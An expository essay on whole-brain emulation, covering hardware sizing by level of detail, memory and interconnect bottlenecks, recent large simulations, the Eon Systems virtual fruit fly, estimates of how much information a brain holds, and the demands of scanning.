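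Three days later, Bradbury (1999), in *Parallel processing & subconscious*, described a huge amount of subconscious parallel processing that people notice only at the highest levels. His evidence was that, while reading, he sometimes noticed a thought unrelated to the book. Molloy (1999) replied with an explanation based on a theory by the neurobiologist William Calvin, in which patterns of activity compete and people call the winning pattern consciousness. The losing patterns stay too weak to notice until the dominant one fades. This competition resembles the race between rules in the hybrid model.

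The sharpest disagreement came in September, when Bradbury (1999), in *Re: We are our genes*, inferred from the brain's processing power that people think about a huge number of things without being aware of them. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in the same thread that high-level thoughts need an enormous amount of low-level activity, but "There are no hidden high-level thoughts." He compared Bradbury's reasoning to calling only a tiny fraction of a computer conscious because nobody can directly test most of its transistors.

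They disagreed less about the amount of processing than about what to call it. Less than a week earlier, Yudkowsky (1999) had written in *Re: Cognution* that the brain's automatic processes were vastly more sophisticated than the chess computer Deep Blue and had much more raw power.

*Is the brain a serial processor?*, a news report posted by Wilken (1999), describes an experiment by Steven Luck and Geoffrey Woodman. People searched a display of coloured blocks for one with a nick in it, knowing that it was probably the red block on the left but could be the green one on the right. Their attention moved from one block to the next about every tenth of a second, as measured by a brain signal that reveals which side a person is attending to. Luck compared the brain to a computer whose millions of transistors work simultaneously but carry out one instruction at a time.

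Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Is the brain a serial processor?*, objected that computers could by then carry out several instructions at once. He also pointed out that the experiment covered only visual items that required a yes-or-no decision. Yudkowsky (1999), replying to Bradbury, welcomed Luck's result and called the parallel activity "supporting cognition". He considered a firing neuron automatic rather than unconscious, because "unconscious" implies something that could also be conscious.

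Bradbury was right about the limits of the experiment, but he was wrong to infer hidden thoughts from the brain's processing power, since all of that power might go into perception, movement and the steps people are aware of. Yudkowsky's analogy shows why the inference fails, but it doesn't rule out hidden thoughts, since a computer can run one program on the screen and others in the background. The better argument for Yudkowsky's view is that experiments have not reliably found unconscious chains of new steps.

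Sterlynne's *Unconscious Processing* (1999) took a position between them that fits the later evidence best. Some of the processing that people don't notice makes up awareness itself, and some, such as the regulation of the body, generally stays outside awareness. Information perceived unconsciously can affect behaviour, but mostly in superficial and automatic ways, so unconscious processing is more likely to contain fragments of thoughts than whole conversations.

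## Size the hardware for an emulation

A computer with 10^15 FLOP/s might be able to do everything a brain does, but an emulation also has to reproduce how one particular brain does it. The hardware it needs depends mostly on the level of detail. Existing machines are fast enough, in raw arithmetic, for a human-sized network of simple spiking neurons. A model that also tracks where protein complexes are inside each cell would need about a trillion times as much computing power.

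### Choose a level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail. They give no FLOP/s for the two coarsest, which model mental functions and brain regions, or for the finest, which models quantum effects. These are their estimates for running a human brain at its natural speed at the other eight:

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
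| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons, state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Also where the complexes are in the cell | 10^9 | 10^30 |
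| 10 | Every molecule | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 |

Each FLOP/s figure is the product of three rough guesses: the number of things to track, the operations per update and the updates per second. Level 5, for example, has 10^15 pieces of neuron, 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, which gives 10^22 FLOP/s. Level 4 has 10^15 connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates per second, which gives 10^19 FLOP/s, so the published 10^18 seems to be a mistake.

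Going from level 4, which models simple spiking neurons, to level 5, which adds ion channels, takes only a quarter more memory but at least 1,000 times as many operations. Someone who plans for level 4 and then finds that ion channels matter would therefore need much faster processors but little extra memory.

The right level of detail depends on whether the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning a level below which finer details cease to matter. An emulator of an old computer can ignore voltages for this reason. In turbulent water, however, small eddies keep affecting large ones, and if the brain works similarly, emulation may not be feasible at all.

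Nobody knows where the brain's cut-off is. In an informal poll at a 2007 Oxford workshop, most participants expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. Two were more optimistic, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. One participant, John Fiala, argued that level 4 is the minimum for capturing an individual but that level 6 or finer is probably necessary. The poll covered only a small group of enthusiasts and specialists, so it is a reason to budget for several levels but not evidence for any of them. The first emulation may need more detail than later ones because its builders won't yet know what they can leave out.

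The estimate can ignore the computing power needed to simulate the emulated person's surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing virtual environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, under a thousandth of their figure for level 4.

### Two scenarios from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues narrowed the question by estimating the hardware needed for two specific models. The simpler one uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, each with a single voltage that adds up inputs while drifting back towards its resting value, and resets after each spike. The effect of a spike at a synapse follows a fixed curve over time.

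The second model divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels, which probably captures the computation in dendrites. Each synapse also has a limited stock of resources that shrinks with use and then recovers, so a rapid series of spikes can have less and less effect.

To estimate the FLOP/s, Zanichelli and colleagues count the arithmetic steps in one update of a model's equations, then multiply by the number of updates per second and the number of neurons or synapses. They assume 16-bit numbers, which modern chips process much faster than the 64-bit numbers traditionally used in scientific computing. The online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), estimates that emulating a human brain would take about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes (1,000 to 3,000 terabytes) of memory. A mouse brain would need roughly a thousandth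 of both.

Neither scenario is an upper limit. An accurate neuron model might need hundreds of compartments instead of five. Both scenarios leave out glia and slow chemical signals, and the estimates exclude the work of fitting the model to data. The most serious omission for emulating a person is long-term learning, because without lasting changes in its synapses, the emulation could not form new memories.

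### Work out the simple case

The following calculation is for a human brain made of simple spiking neurons, running at natural speed.

1. Start with the number of synapses. The estimate from brain volume is 1.5 × 10^14.
2. Multiply by the updates per second. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a time-based model makes 10,000 updates per synapse, for a total of 1.5 × 10^18. At one spike per second, an event-driven model makes only 1.5 × 10^14.
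3. Multiply by the operations per update. At seven operations, the time-based model needs about 10^19 FLOP/s for its synapses, in line with the 2025 estimate, and the event-driven model needs 10^15.
4. Add the neurons. A simple neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so 86 billion of them need between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s in either model.
5. Multiply the synapses by the bytes that each one occupies. At 4 bytes, they take up 600 terabytes.
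6. Divide by the memory of one processor. With 80 gigabytes each, the model needs 7,500 processors just to hold its synapses.

The event-driven total is a few thousand times lower than the time-based one. It is close to Carlsmith's best guess for the whole brain, but this isn't independent confirmation, because he also counted synapses only when spikes arrive. A common mistake is to size the hardware from an event-driven estimate and then plan to run time-based software, which most laboratories still use.

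The saving is smaller for detailed neurons, because their voltages change continuously and the computer must keep updating them between spikes. At 1.2 million operations per second for each compartment, 86 billion five-compartment neurons need 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, however rarely their synapses change. Event-driven synapses would therefore reduce a total of 10^19 FLOP/s only about twentyfold. Zanichelli and colleagues, using their own operation counts, still find a saving of several orders of magnitude. They add that the saving can shrink in dense networks with many spikes, where tracking the events itself takes a lot of computation.

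Four bytes can store little about a synapse. Each of the 7,500 processors would hold about 11 million neurons, and specifying which of them a synapse belongs to takes 24 bits. That leaves 8 bits for the synapse's strength, and none for how long its signals take to arrive or how recently it was active. The 1 to 3 petabytes in the 2025 estimate allow for two to five 4-byte numbers per synapse and would fill the memory of 12,500 to 37,500 processors. Sandberg and Bostrom's 8 petabytes would fill 100,000.

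### Memory and links limit the speed

A processor must read a synapse's data from memory before updating the synapse. If each processor reads 3 terabytes per second, reading all 80 gigabytes takes 27 milliseconds. A time-based model that reads everything at every 0.1-millisecond step would therefore run about 270 times slower than real time.

Arithmetic alone would barely slow the emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, a common type of AI processor, can perform more than 10^20 FLOP/s, or 10^15 per chip. At that speed, 7,500 chips could perform the simple model's 10^19 operations for each second of brain time in about 1.3 seconds. The chips would sit idle nearly all the time until data arrived from memory. Buying more processors would help, because each would have less memory to read, but reaching natural speed this way would take about two million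 of them.

An event-driven model reads far less. At 1.5 × 10^14 synaptic events per second and 4 bytes per event, each processor has to fetch only 80 gigabytes per second, under 3% of what it can read. But memory works fastest when a program reads long stretches in order. Spikes arrive unpredictably and their targets are scattered through memory, which can waste most of the available speed.

Brain simulations run far below their hardware's peak arithmetic speed. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest so far, a model with 86 billion neurons that ran on 18,432 nodes (separate computers) of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the nodes' combined peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

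Processors also have to send spikes to each other. With 1.5 × 10^14 synapses in the brain, a neuron has about 1,700 on average. If a neuron's synapses were spread at random over 7,500 processors, each of its spikes would have to reach about 1,550 of them. Placing connected neurons on the same processor reduces the traffic, but the brain has many long-distance connections. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) identifies this exchange of spikes as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons.

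Most of the messages are also too small for the hardware. They averaged 357 bytes in CerebroSim, while a supercomputer's links approach full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sending such messages separately would use about 4% of a link's capacity, so Feng and colleagues bundle messages going in the same direction. Processors lose more time waiting for each other at the end of every step, which *OACM* (2026) tries to reduce by synchronizing them less strictly.

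The imbalance has grown for decades. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has improved about threefold every two years, memory speed 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, ten years makes arithmetic 243 times faster, memory about 10 times faster and links about 5 times faster. Memory capacity has lagged too. El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024, performs 42,400 times as many operations per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

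In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom instead considered processing power the more serious obstacle. The Future of Humanity Institute later left storage out of a forecast because it thought computers would very likely have enough. The figures in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap implied that a billion dollars would first buy enough processing power for level 4 sometime between 2008 and 2023, and enough memory by about 2005. El Capitan, a machine of a class that typically costs $600 million, has enough processing power by their published figure, so the 2023 date was nearly right. But it has 5,400 terabytes of fast memory, less than the 8,000 they estimated level 4 would need, although slower memory would have been cheaper.

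If a rule and a random number generator produced a simulation's wiring, the computer can save memory by regenerating the synapses whenever a neuron fires instead of storing them. Feng and colleagues combined this method with a more compact index and cut memory use to 22% of the original in a test on a small part of the brain model. Izhikevich had earlier used the same method in his large simulation. It can't work for an emulation of a person, because the person's synapses depend on their experiences and can't be regenerated from a short rule. So even if a simulation fits on a machine, an emulation of the same size may not.

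### How much faster than life could it run?

An emulation's speed depends on how quickly its parts can affect each other, and signals between chips take far longer than a transistor takes to switch. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) suggests that an uploaded person could run faster than real time and notes that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons, but the comparison is misleading because it leaves out this delay.

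Suppose a spike takes at least 1 millisecond to affect a neuron on another processor. The two processors can then work separately through 1 millisecond of brain time before they have to exchange spikes. The exchange itself takes time, so the highest possible speed-up is

delay in the brain ÷ delay between processors

Feng and colleagues measured 1.07 microseconds for the shortest trip between two LineShine nodes. Dividing 1 millisecond by this gives a limit of about 930 times natural speed. If a message needs five such trips in a row, the limit falls to about 190. Both figures leave no time for computing, so the real limit must be lower.

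The limit also depends on where the neurons are. Neighbouring neurons have the shortest delays, and a designer can put them on the same chip. Signals between distant regions take longer, so the computer has more time to deliver them. CerebroSim already uses these delays to send spikes before they are due. Faster links would raise the limit, but no signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 metres in a microsecond.

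Today's models are far from this limit. Golosio and colleagues simulated patches of 32 visual areas of macaque cortex. Their model had only 4.1 million neurons, yet it ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 processors.

Adding processors speeds up the emulation of a single brain, but with diminishing returns. When Feng and colleagues quadrupled the number of nodes running a model of half a human brain, from 2,304 to 9,216, the model ran 3.7 times as fast. Doubling the number again made it only 1.5 times as fast, because the computer could no longer send all the spikes while it was computing. This is a case of Amdahl's law, because the time spent on communication doesn't shrink as nodes are added and so limits the total speedup.

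More processors can always run more copies. If one emulation needs 7,500 processors, 75,000 can run ten. The ten copies could work on ten problems, or on separate parts of one problem, but none would think faster than a single copy. A forecast of what emulations could do should therefore state speed and number of copies separately, instead of multiplying them into one figure for "thinking power".

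### The largest runs

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes |
| Human brain, Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes |
| Random network, Golosio and colleagues | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | 1,024 GPUs |
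| Human brain, Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes |

The GPUs in the table are graphics processors, chips that perform many calculations at once. The cerebellum model ran 578 times slower than real time. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports 65 seconds of computing for each second of simulated brain activity when neurons averaged 7 spikes per second, and 119 seconds when they averaged 30. At the faster speed, a conscious step of 200 milliseconds would take 13 seconds. Feng and colleagues report about 2,900 seconds of computing but not how long a period of brain activity it covered, so their figures aren't enough to calculate a slowdown.

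Fewer spikes would not have sped up Lu and colleagues' model very much. Extrapolating their results to one spike per second suggests that it would still run about 50 times slower than real time. Reading memory could account for part of this slowdown. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes the same platform, lists 16 gigabytes of memory per GPU and a read speed of 1 terabyte per second. Reading all of that memory takes 16 milliseconds, so doing it at every 1-millisecond time step could alone make the model 16 times slower than real time. Lu and colleagues name both memory access and communication as limits.

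The mouse simulation from Japan's University of Electro-Communications (2025) has far fewer neurons but much more detail. It tracks ion flows and voltages in many compartments along each neuron's branches (Allen Institute, *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*). It ran on Fugaku with about 60 neurons per node, while Lu and colleagues simulated about 6 million per GPU. A human cortex has roughly 1,800 times as many neurons as the mouse model, so simulating it at 60 neurons per node would take 260 million nodes.

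None of these runs is an emulation of a person. Zanichelli and colleagues require even a minimal emulation to include nearly all of a brain's neurons and to follow an accurate map of its synapses. No such map exists for a human brain, and current scanning methods are far from producing one.

Lu and colleagues instead used brain scans of one of the paper's own authors. The scans divide the cortex into about 20,000 small blocks, each with some 800,000 neurons, and show roughly how strongly the blocks are connected. The researchers then generated individual connections at random to match those strengths. The model has at most about 1,000 synapses per neuron, no signal delays and no learning. CerebroSim includes delays but sets both them and the synapse strengths at random. The author's memories presumably depend on which of his neurons connect and how strongly, and random draws don't preserve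 that.

The model of Lu and colleagues did reproduce scans of the author's resting brain with an average correlation of 0.93, but the average across the brain fell to 0.53 while the author rated pictures. The resting result is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had adjusted the model to fit those scans and each measurement averages the activity of a whole block. They fitted a network of only 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, and report that larger networks gave highly consistent signals. If networks of such different sizes produce nearly the same scan, a matching scan can't confirm that the individual neurons are right.

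The human-scale runs show that a computer can hold and update a network of this size. They are most useful to someone planning an emulation as measurements of how much memory and communication such a network needs.

### What the fruit fly model shows

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a virtual fruit fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Its brain model is based on a map of a real fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The time-based version needs about 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s and 200 megabytes, calculated by the same method as the simple human case. A single GPU can easily provide both.

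Andregg called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and said it achieved 91% behaviour accuracy using the wiring, connection strengths based on synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The announcement doesn't explain what the 91% measures. If the claim held in general, level 4 would be detailed enough for a fly, and perhaps for a person.

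The company's technical description, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), supports a narrower claim. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts events such as contact with virtual sugar or dust into activity in the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then calculates which other neurons fire. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands from the brain to the body, and the software uses the activity of a few of them to set the fly's speed and direction or to start grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, which the developers of the virtual body had trained to imitate real flies, move the legs.

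The walking is poor evidence for the brain model because the controllers can already produce walking. Eon Systems' staff also set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. Activity in the fly's detailed visual system hardly influences its behavior, and Eon calls it somewhat "decorative".

Grooming and feeding are better evidence. In an earlier version of the brain model, which had no body, activity in the right sensory neurons spread through the wiring to the neurons that trigger these actions, without anyone specifying the path. For short, innate responses, a good wiring map and very simple neurons can therefore be enough to connect a stimulus to the right action. This makes level 4 a sensible first attempt for other animals.

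The fly model is much weaker evidence about emulating a person. Nearly all flies share these responses, so the model could reproduce them without capturing anything about the individual fly that provided the map. It also can't learn, and it has almost none of the internal states, such as hunger and arousal, that change how a real fly responds to the same taste. Eon Systems itself warns against treating the simulated fly as proof that structure alone is enough to recover the animal's full behaviour.

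The model also leaves out the part of the nervous system that corresponds to a spinal cord. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* (2026) describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system that suggests many local circuits work together to control behaviour. A brain model that uses trained controllers for the body can't show how much those circuits contribute.

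A better test would be to teach a fly to avoid a smell, map its brain, and check whether the model avoids the smell too. Success would show that the map and the simple neurons had preserved something this fly had learned. If the model failed despite an accurate map, its builders could add detail one level at a time until it succeeded, then estimate the hardware for a human brain at that level of detail.

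## Ask whether the conscious stream could be copied alone

An emulation needs thousands of processors mainly because it has to hold and update every synapse. Conscious behaviour delivers only about 10 bits per second, so a lifetime of it would fit on a memory stick. This doesn't establish that a much smaller machine could hold everything a person has learned and can express, because we can't work out from the amount of information in a brain where it is, how to read it or how much computing it takes to use it.

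### Five gigabytes in a 60-terabyte brain

The numbers behind this idea come from Zheng and Meister, who first calculate how much the brain could store. If it has 10^14 synapses and the strength of each takes about 5 bits to describe, describing them all takes 5 × 10^14 bits, or about 63 terabytes, which they round to 50.

They then calculate how much information could have got in. The human genome has 3 billion bases, each one of four kinds, so it holds 6 × 10^9 bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. Someone who learned 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would take in 3.2 × 10^10 bits, just under 4 gigabytes. The total is less than a ten-thousandth of what the synapses could hold. (Zheng and Meister describe this learner as matching a champion card memoriser, but at the champion's 17.7 bits per second the result would be 7 gigabytes. The difference hardly matters here.)

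Memory tests suggest even less. The essay *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* reports a 1986 study by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who estimated that people retain one or two bits per second from reading or looking at pictures. Once forgetting is subtracted, this leaves 1.4 × 10^9 bits over 70 years, or less than 0.2 gigabytes. The estimate covers only what people can show on such tests, so it leaves out skills like riding a bicycle.

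Estimates of the brain's capacity also vary. *Evolution of the human brain* cites 1.25 terabytes, while Sandberg and Bostrom allow 8,000 terabytes for a network of spiking neurons. Even the lower figure is about 250 times the 5 gigabytes that Zheng and Meister think a brain ever needs to represent.

However, their sum counts only genes and experience, and leaves out chance. Sandberg (2012), in *How many persons can there be*, points out that people have far fewer genes than neural connections, and that a partly random process before birth produces the connections. Chance can affect personality too. Zanichelli and colleagues report that genetically identical mice develop stable differences in anxiety and sociability even in standardised laboratory conditions. If chance wiring helps to make a person who they are, a copy has to reproduce it, even though the brain didn't learn it. Nobody knows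 how many bits this would add.

### What unnoticed experience might add

Another objection is that the brain might store fine detail from the millions of images that pass over the retina, even if nobody can report it. Zheng and Meister reply that the kittens raised among vertical stripes learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, from the narrow range of edge angles they saw. They expect a similarly small number of bits for the typical colours and the mix of coarse and fine detail in a scene.

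The number is small because the brain doesn't have to learn these properties separately for each point in the visual field, since they are much the same everywhere. The human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and cells of one type follow the same wiring rules across the retina. A change in one gene can therefore alter the circuit in thousands of places. Image-recognition networks save parameters in a similar way, by applying one small set of weights to every part of a picture.

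The calculation isn't quite right. Log₂(180/40) measures how much knowing the range reduces the kitten's uncertainty about each new edge. Describing the range itself takes more information, about 15 bits to give its centre and width to the nearest degree, with 180 options for each. That is still tiny, so the conclusion holds for this kind of learning.

But the reply doesn't cover experience that differs from place to place or person to person. People learn faces, voices, the layout of a town and the accent of their region, often without trying, and no short formula describes these. Zheng and Meister say that nobody has made a convincing proposal for how such information could bypass the limit of 10 bits per second. The lack of a proposal is a reason to doubt that it could, but it isn't a measurement.

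The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued for a much larger amount. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* quotes his argument that a brain has about 10^14 synapses and lives for about 10^9 seconds, so setting all the synapses would take about 10^5 constraints per second, and only the senses deliver that many. This assumes that data must determine each synapse. Zheng and Meister start from the same surplus of synapses and conclude that the brain has enough of them to store information very inefficiently.

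Even if Hinton is right, unnoticed learning may not add much that is personal. People see similar worlds and fall for the same optical illusions, so much of what they learn this way should be common to everyone. Someone who already had an accurate model of a typical human brain would need to add only what differs in a particular person. So a person's recallable knowledge could plausibly amount to a few gigabytes or less, but nobody has a good estimate of everything a brain has learned.

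### Why a small content doesn't make a small emulation

If 3.2 × 10^10 learned bits were spread evenly over 10^14 synapses, there would be about one bit for every 3,000 synapses. No one could tell which synapses to keep, because we don't know how the brain encodes memories. A memory probably depends on many synapses, each of which may also serve other memories. A scanner therefore has to record every synapse, and an emulation has to run them all, until someone works out which details are redundant.

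Engineers can often shrink a trained artificial network by training a smaller one to imitate it, and *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* suggests that something similar might work for brains. But engineers start with a large working network that they can test as often as they like, so doing the same for a brain would require building the full emulation first. After that, the method could reduce the computation that later copies need.

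The amount of stored information also doesn't determine how much computation is needed to use it. The essay puts the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which beats every human player, at about 300 megabytes. The program has to run through that data again for every position it evaluates, so a small file can still need a powerful computer. Each step of the conscious stream likewise depends on parallel work, such as recognising objects and retrieving memories, so a copy of the stream alone would have no options to choose between.

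Some of the content may not be in the synapses. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, collects evidence against a purely synaptic theory of memory. Most of the dendritic spines in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, are replaced about every two weeks, while memories can last a lifetime. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook speculates that neurons store long-term memories through the way they read their DNA. The evidence for that mechanism is thin, and these findings don't show that synapses are unimportant, but they make it risky to assume that a map of synapses contains everything a person remembers.

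### What behaviour reveals about a brain

If nobody can read the content from the synapses, one could try to infer it from what a person says and does. At 10 bits per second, specifying 5 × 10^14 bits would take 5 × 10^13 seconds, or about 1.6 million years.

A diary contains far less information than it takes to specify the brain that wrote it. Many different brains, with different childhoods, could have produced the same text, and the text isn't enough to identify which one did. A language model trained on the diary would therefore fill the gaps with made-up memories.

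Zanichelli and colleagues cite Sandberg for this argument. He asked how much information it would take to reconstruct a person from outside records, given unlimited computing power:

1. Take a brain with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses. The synapses can connect pairs of neurons in about 10^(7 × 10^15) ways, so picking out one wiring takes 23 petabits (a petabit is 10^15 bits).
2. Assume that two brains with 90% of their connections in common are the same person. This lowers the requirement only to about 20 petabits.
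3. Assume that the person reveals 10,000 bits per second, a generous figure that treats every movement or lack of movement of some 639 muscles as informative.
4. Divide. The result is about 63,000 years.

Real behaviour reveals much less than that, because people repeat themselves. An observer learns something from seeing a nervous habit once, but very little from seeing it again.

Recording everything the person sees and hears doesn't solve the problem either. Two programs can store different things from the same input, and babies already differ in personality, so a recording would have to come with a description of the brain that received it.

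The time needed depends enormously on what has to be specified:

| What is specified | Bits | Time at 10 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memories after 70 years, Landauer | 1.4 × 10^9 | 4 years |
| A century of learning, Zheng and Meister | 3.2 × 10^10 | 100 years |
| Capacity cited in *Evolution of the human brain* | 10^13 | 32,000 years |
| Strengths of all synapses, Zheng and Meister | 5 × 10^14 | 1.6 million years |
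| Wiring of one person's brain, Sandberg | 2 × 10^16 | 63 million years |

The last two rows assume that every combination of strengths or connections is equally likely, though most would not produce a working brain. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* makes the best case for the top of the table. On average, genes account for about half of the variation in measured human traits, and many traits help predict others. People who lose a whole hemisphere to surgery also typically recover well. If people are small variations on a common design, good records might capture much more of a person than Sandberg's figures suggest.

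That hope depends on an accurate model of a typical human brain, which nobody has. And while a genome helps to predict traits such as height or temperament, it doesn't reveal memories, such as what happened on someone's tenth birthday. Few people leave enough of a record, either. The essay estimates that someone who typed during every waking moment of their life would produce about 22 gigabytes of text. At 1 bit per character, that is under 3 gigabytes of information, less than the table gives for a century of learning. Records could make a simulation more convincing, but they are a poor substitute for the brain.

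### Replace some parts with cheaper programs

A compromise is to copy most of the brain in detail and replace the parts that engineers understand best with ordinary programs. The estimated saving is the computation needed to emulate the replaced neurons and synapses, minus the computation needed to run the programs and translate signals in both directions. The best parts to replace have a known function, connect to the rest of the brain through relatively few fibres and hold little that the person has learned.

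The retina fits this description well. It sends its output through about a million fibres, and Zanichelli and colleagues report the argument that people can lose or replace retinas and cochleas (the sound-sensing organs of the inner ear) without losing their identity or core memories. But replacing a retina saves practically nothing, because it has only about 100 million neurons, a thousandth as many as the brain, and most estimates for the brain leave it out anyway.

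The cerebellum looks more promising because it has four fifths of the neurons. Its share of the synapses is much smaller. A human-scale model of it has 5.4 trillion, while Zanichelli and colleagues give 164 trillion for the neocortex, so the cerebellum has perhaps 3% of the total. The saving therefore depends on the kind of emulation:

- In a time-based emulation with simple neurons, synapses take nearly all of the computing and memory, so replacing the cerebellum saves about 3%.
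- In an event-driven emulation with five detailed compartments per neuron, neurons take nearly all of the computing, so it saves up to 80%. The true saving would be smaller, since most cerebellar neurons are tiny and wouldn't need five compartments.

Programs have already replaced a small part of what the cerebellum does. *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System* (Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues, 2014) describes a computer model that took over eyeblink learning in rats. In this training, a sound comes a few hundred milliseconds before a puff of air to the eye, and the animal learns to blink in time. Anaesthesia had shut down the rats' own circuit, but with the model connected they learned the response, retained it and unlearned it when the training changed. *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis* describes a similar experiment with the circuit on a chip. Anaesthetised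 rats don't normally produce learned blinks, so the blinks must have come from the chip.

These experiments cover one reflex. In *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020) also tested their human-scale model on only one, an eye movement that follows a moving scene. No program yet does everything a cerebellum does.

People born without a cerebellum give some idea of how a bad replacement could impair an emulated person. According to *Small but Mighty*, every well-studied case involved problems with both movement and thinking, such as late walking, slurred speech, delayed language and low intelligence. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* cautions that the data are few and inconsistent, partly because many patients die early. A working program should do better than no cerebellum,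 but a standard one would lack whatever the person's own cerebellum had learned, so the emulated person might remember years of piano lessons but play like a beginner.

Practice might restore some of these skills. Many could be lost anyway, because the brain and spinal cord tune movements to the length and weight of a person's limbs, and the emulation may have a different body. A violinist might consider this a serious loss, but someone who mainly wants to preserve their memories might not.

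Replacing the visual cortex is riskier. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* notes that vision programs of about 500 megabytes match people on many tasks, while vision may occupy as much as 20% of the brain. But the visual cortex exchanges signals with many other regions in a code nobody fully understands, and it takes part in conscious steps such as tracing a curve. A program that named objects correctly could still change what the person sees or imagines. The cortex as a whole has nearly all of the synapses, so a simple time-based emulation can't need much less computation unless it replaces parts like this.

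### What a scan has to capture

Whatever remains must come from a scan. The scan must at least show which neurons connect, how strong each synapse is, and whether it excites or inhibits its target. More detailed models also need the types of receptors and ion channels in each cell. Electron microscopes can show the wiring but reveal very little about these molecules. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can make out synapses, can also label some of them, but nobody has used it on anything close to a whole human brain.

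Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of one human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). That is more than 30 million times the 63 terabytes needed to describe the synapses' strengths, because the images have to show all the tissue that software then searches for synapses. Taking the images within ten years would require about 30,000 electron microscopes.

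People also have to correct the software's mistakes. In the mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they checked. At that rate, checking all 86 billion neurons in a brain would take 150 million working years. This obstacle is the most likely to shrink, since newer AI methods have already cut key error rates at least tenfold.

Even a perfect wiring map would not show how the neurons behave. Researchers can record neurons in a living small animal and then map the same brain. No known method can record every neuron in a living human brain, so an emulation's builders would have to infer each neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably. Tuning the emulation to match a few recordings wouldn't be enough, because different combinations of settings can produce similar activity.

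A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang at the University of Warwick concludes that such limits on data, more than computing power, determine how closely a model can match an individual brain. The university's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes the review's "measurement-defined emulation scale", which ranks models by how detailed, complete and up to date their data are rather than by their number of neurons. The Brighter Side of News reports that, by this standard, the human-scale simulations already running on supercomputers are only partial counterparts of a person. The hardware estimates support the review's conclusion, at least for simple neuron models.

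The review recommends combining electron microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and MRI scans of the individual's whole brain. This could produce useful medical models, but its obvious weakness for copying a person is that the finest details would come from other people's tissue or from averages. Even the individual's own scans may contribute little at present. Researchers who build such models write in MedBound Times that most perform hardly any better than they would with a random stranger's wiring.

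The review also calls for models that keep changing as new measurements arrive. A doctor choosing a treatment needs such a model, but an emulation made from a preserved brain doesn't need these updates, because it only has to be accurate at the moment of the scan and can then learn for itself.

Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes to train a model on less invasive data, namely detailed MRI scans, magnetic recordings with millisecond timing, and behaviour. The hypothesis is that a model that matches all of these will also predict activity at a finer scale than the scanners can measure, perhaps as well as if researchers had put electrodes in the brain. The scans and magnetic recordings aren't subject to the limit of 10 bits per second on behaviour, so the calculation of 1.6 million years doesn't rule out the idea. But the project plans to train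 its model on many people. If it succeeds, it could help to supply the accurate model of a typical brain that reconstruction from records lacks, but the memories of any one person would still have to come from another source.

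## Use the estimates to forecast human-level AI

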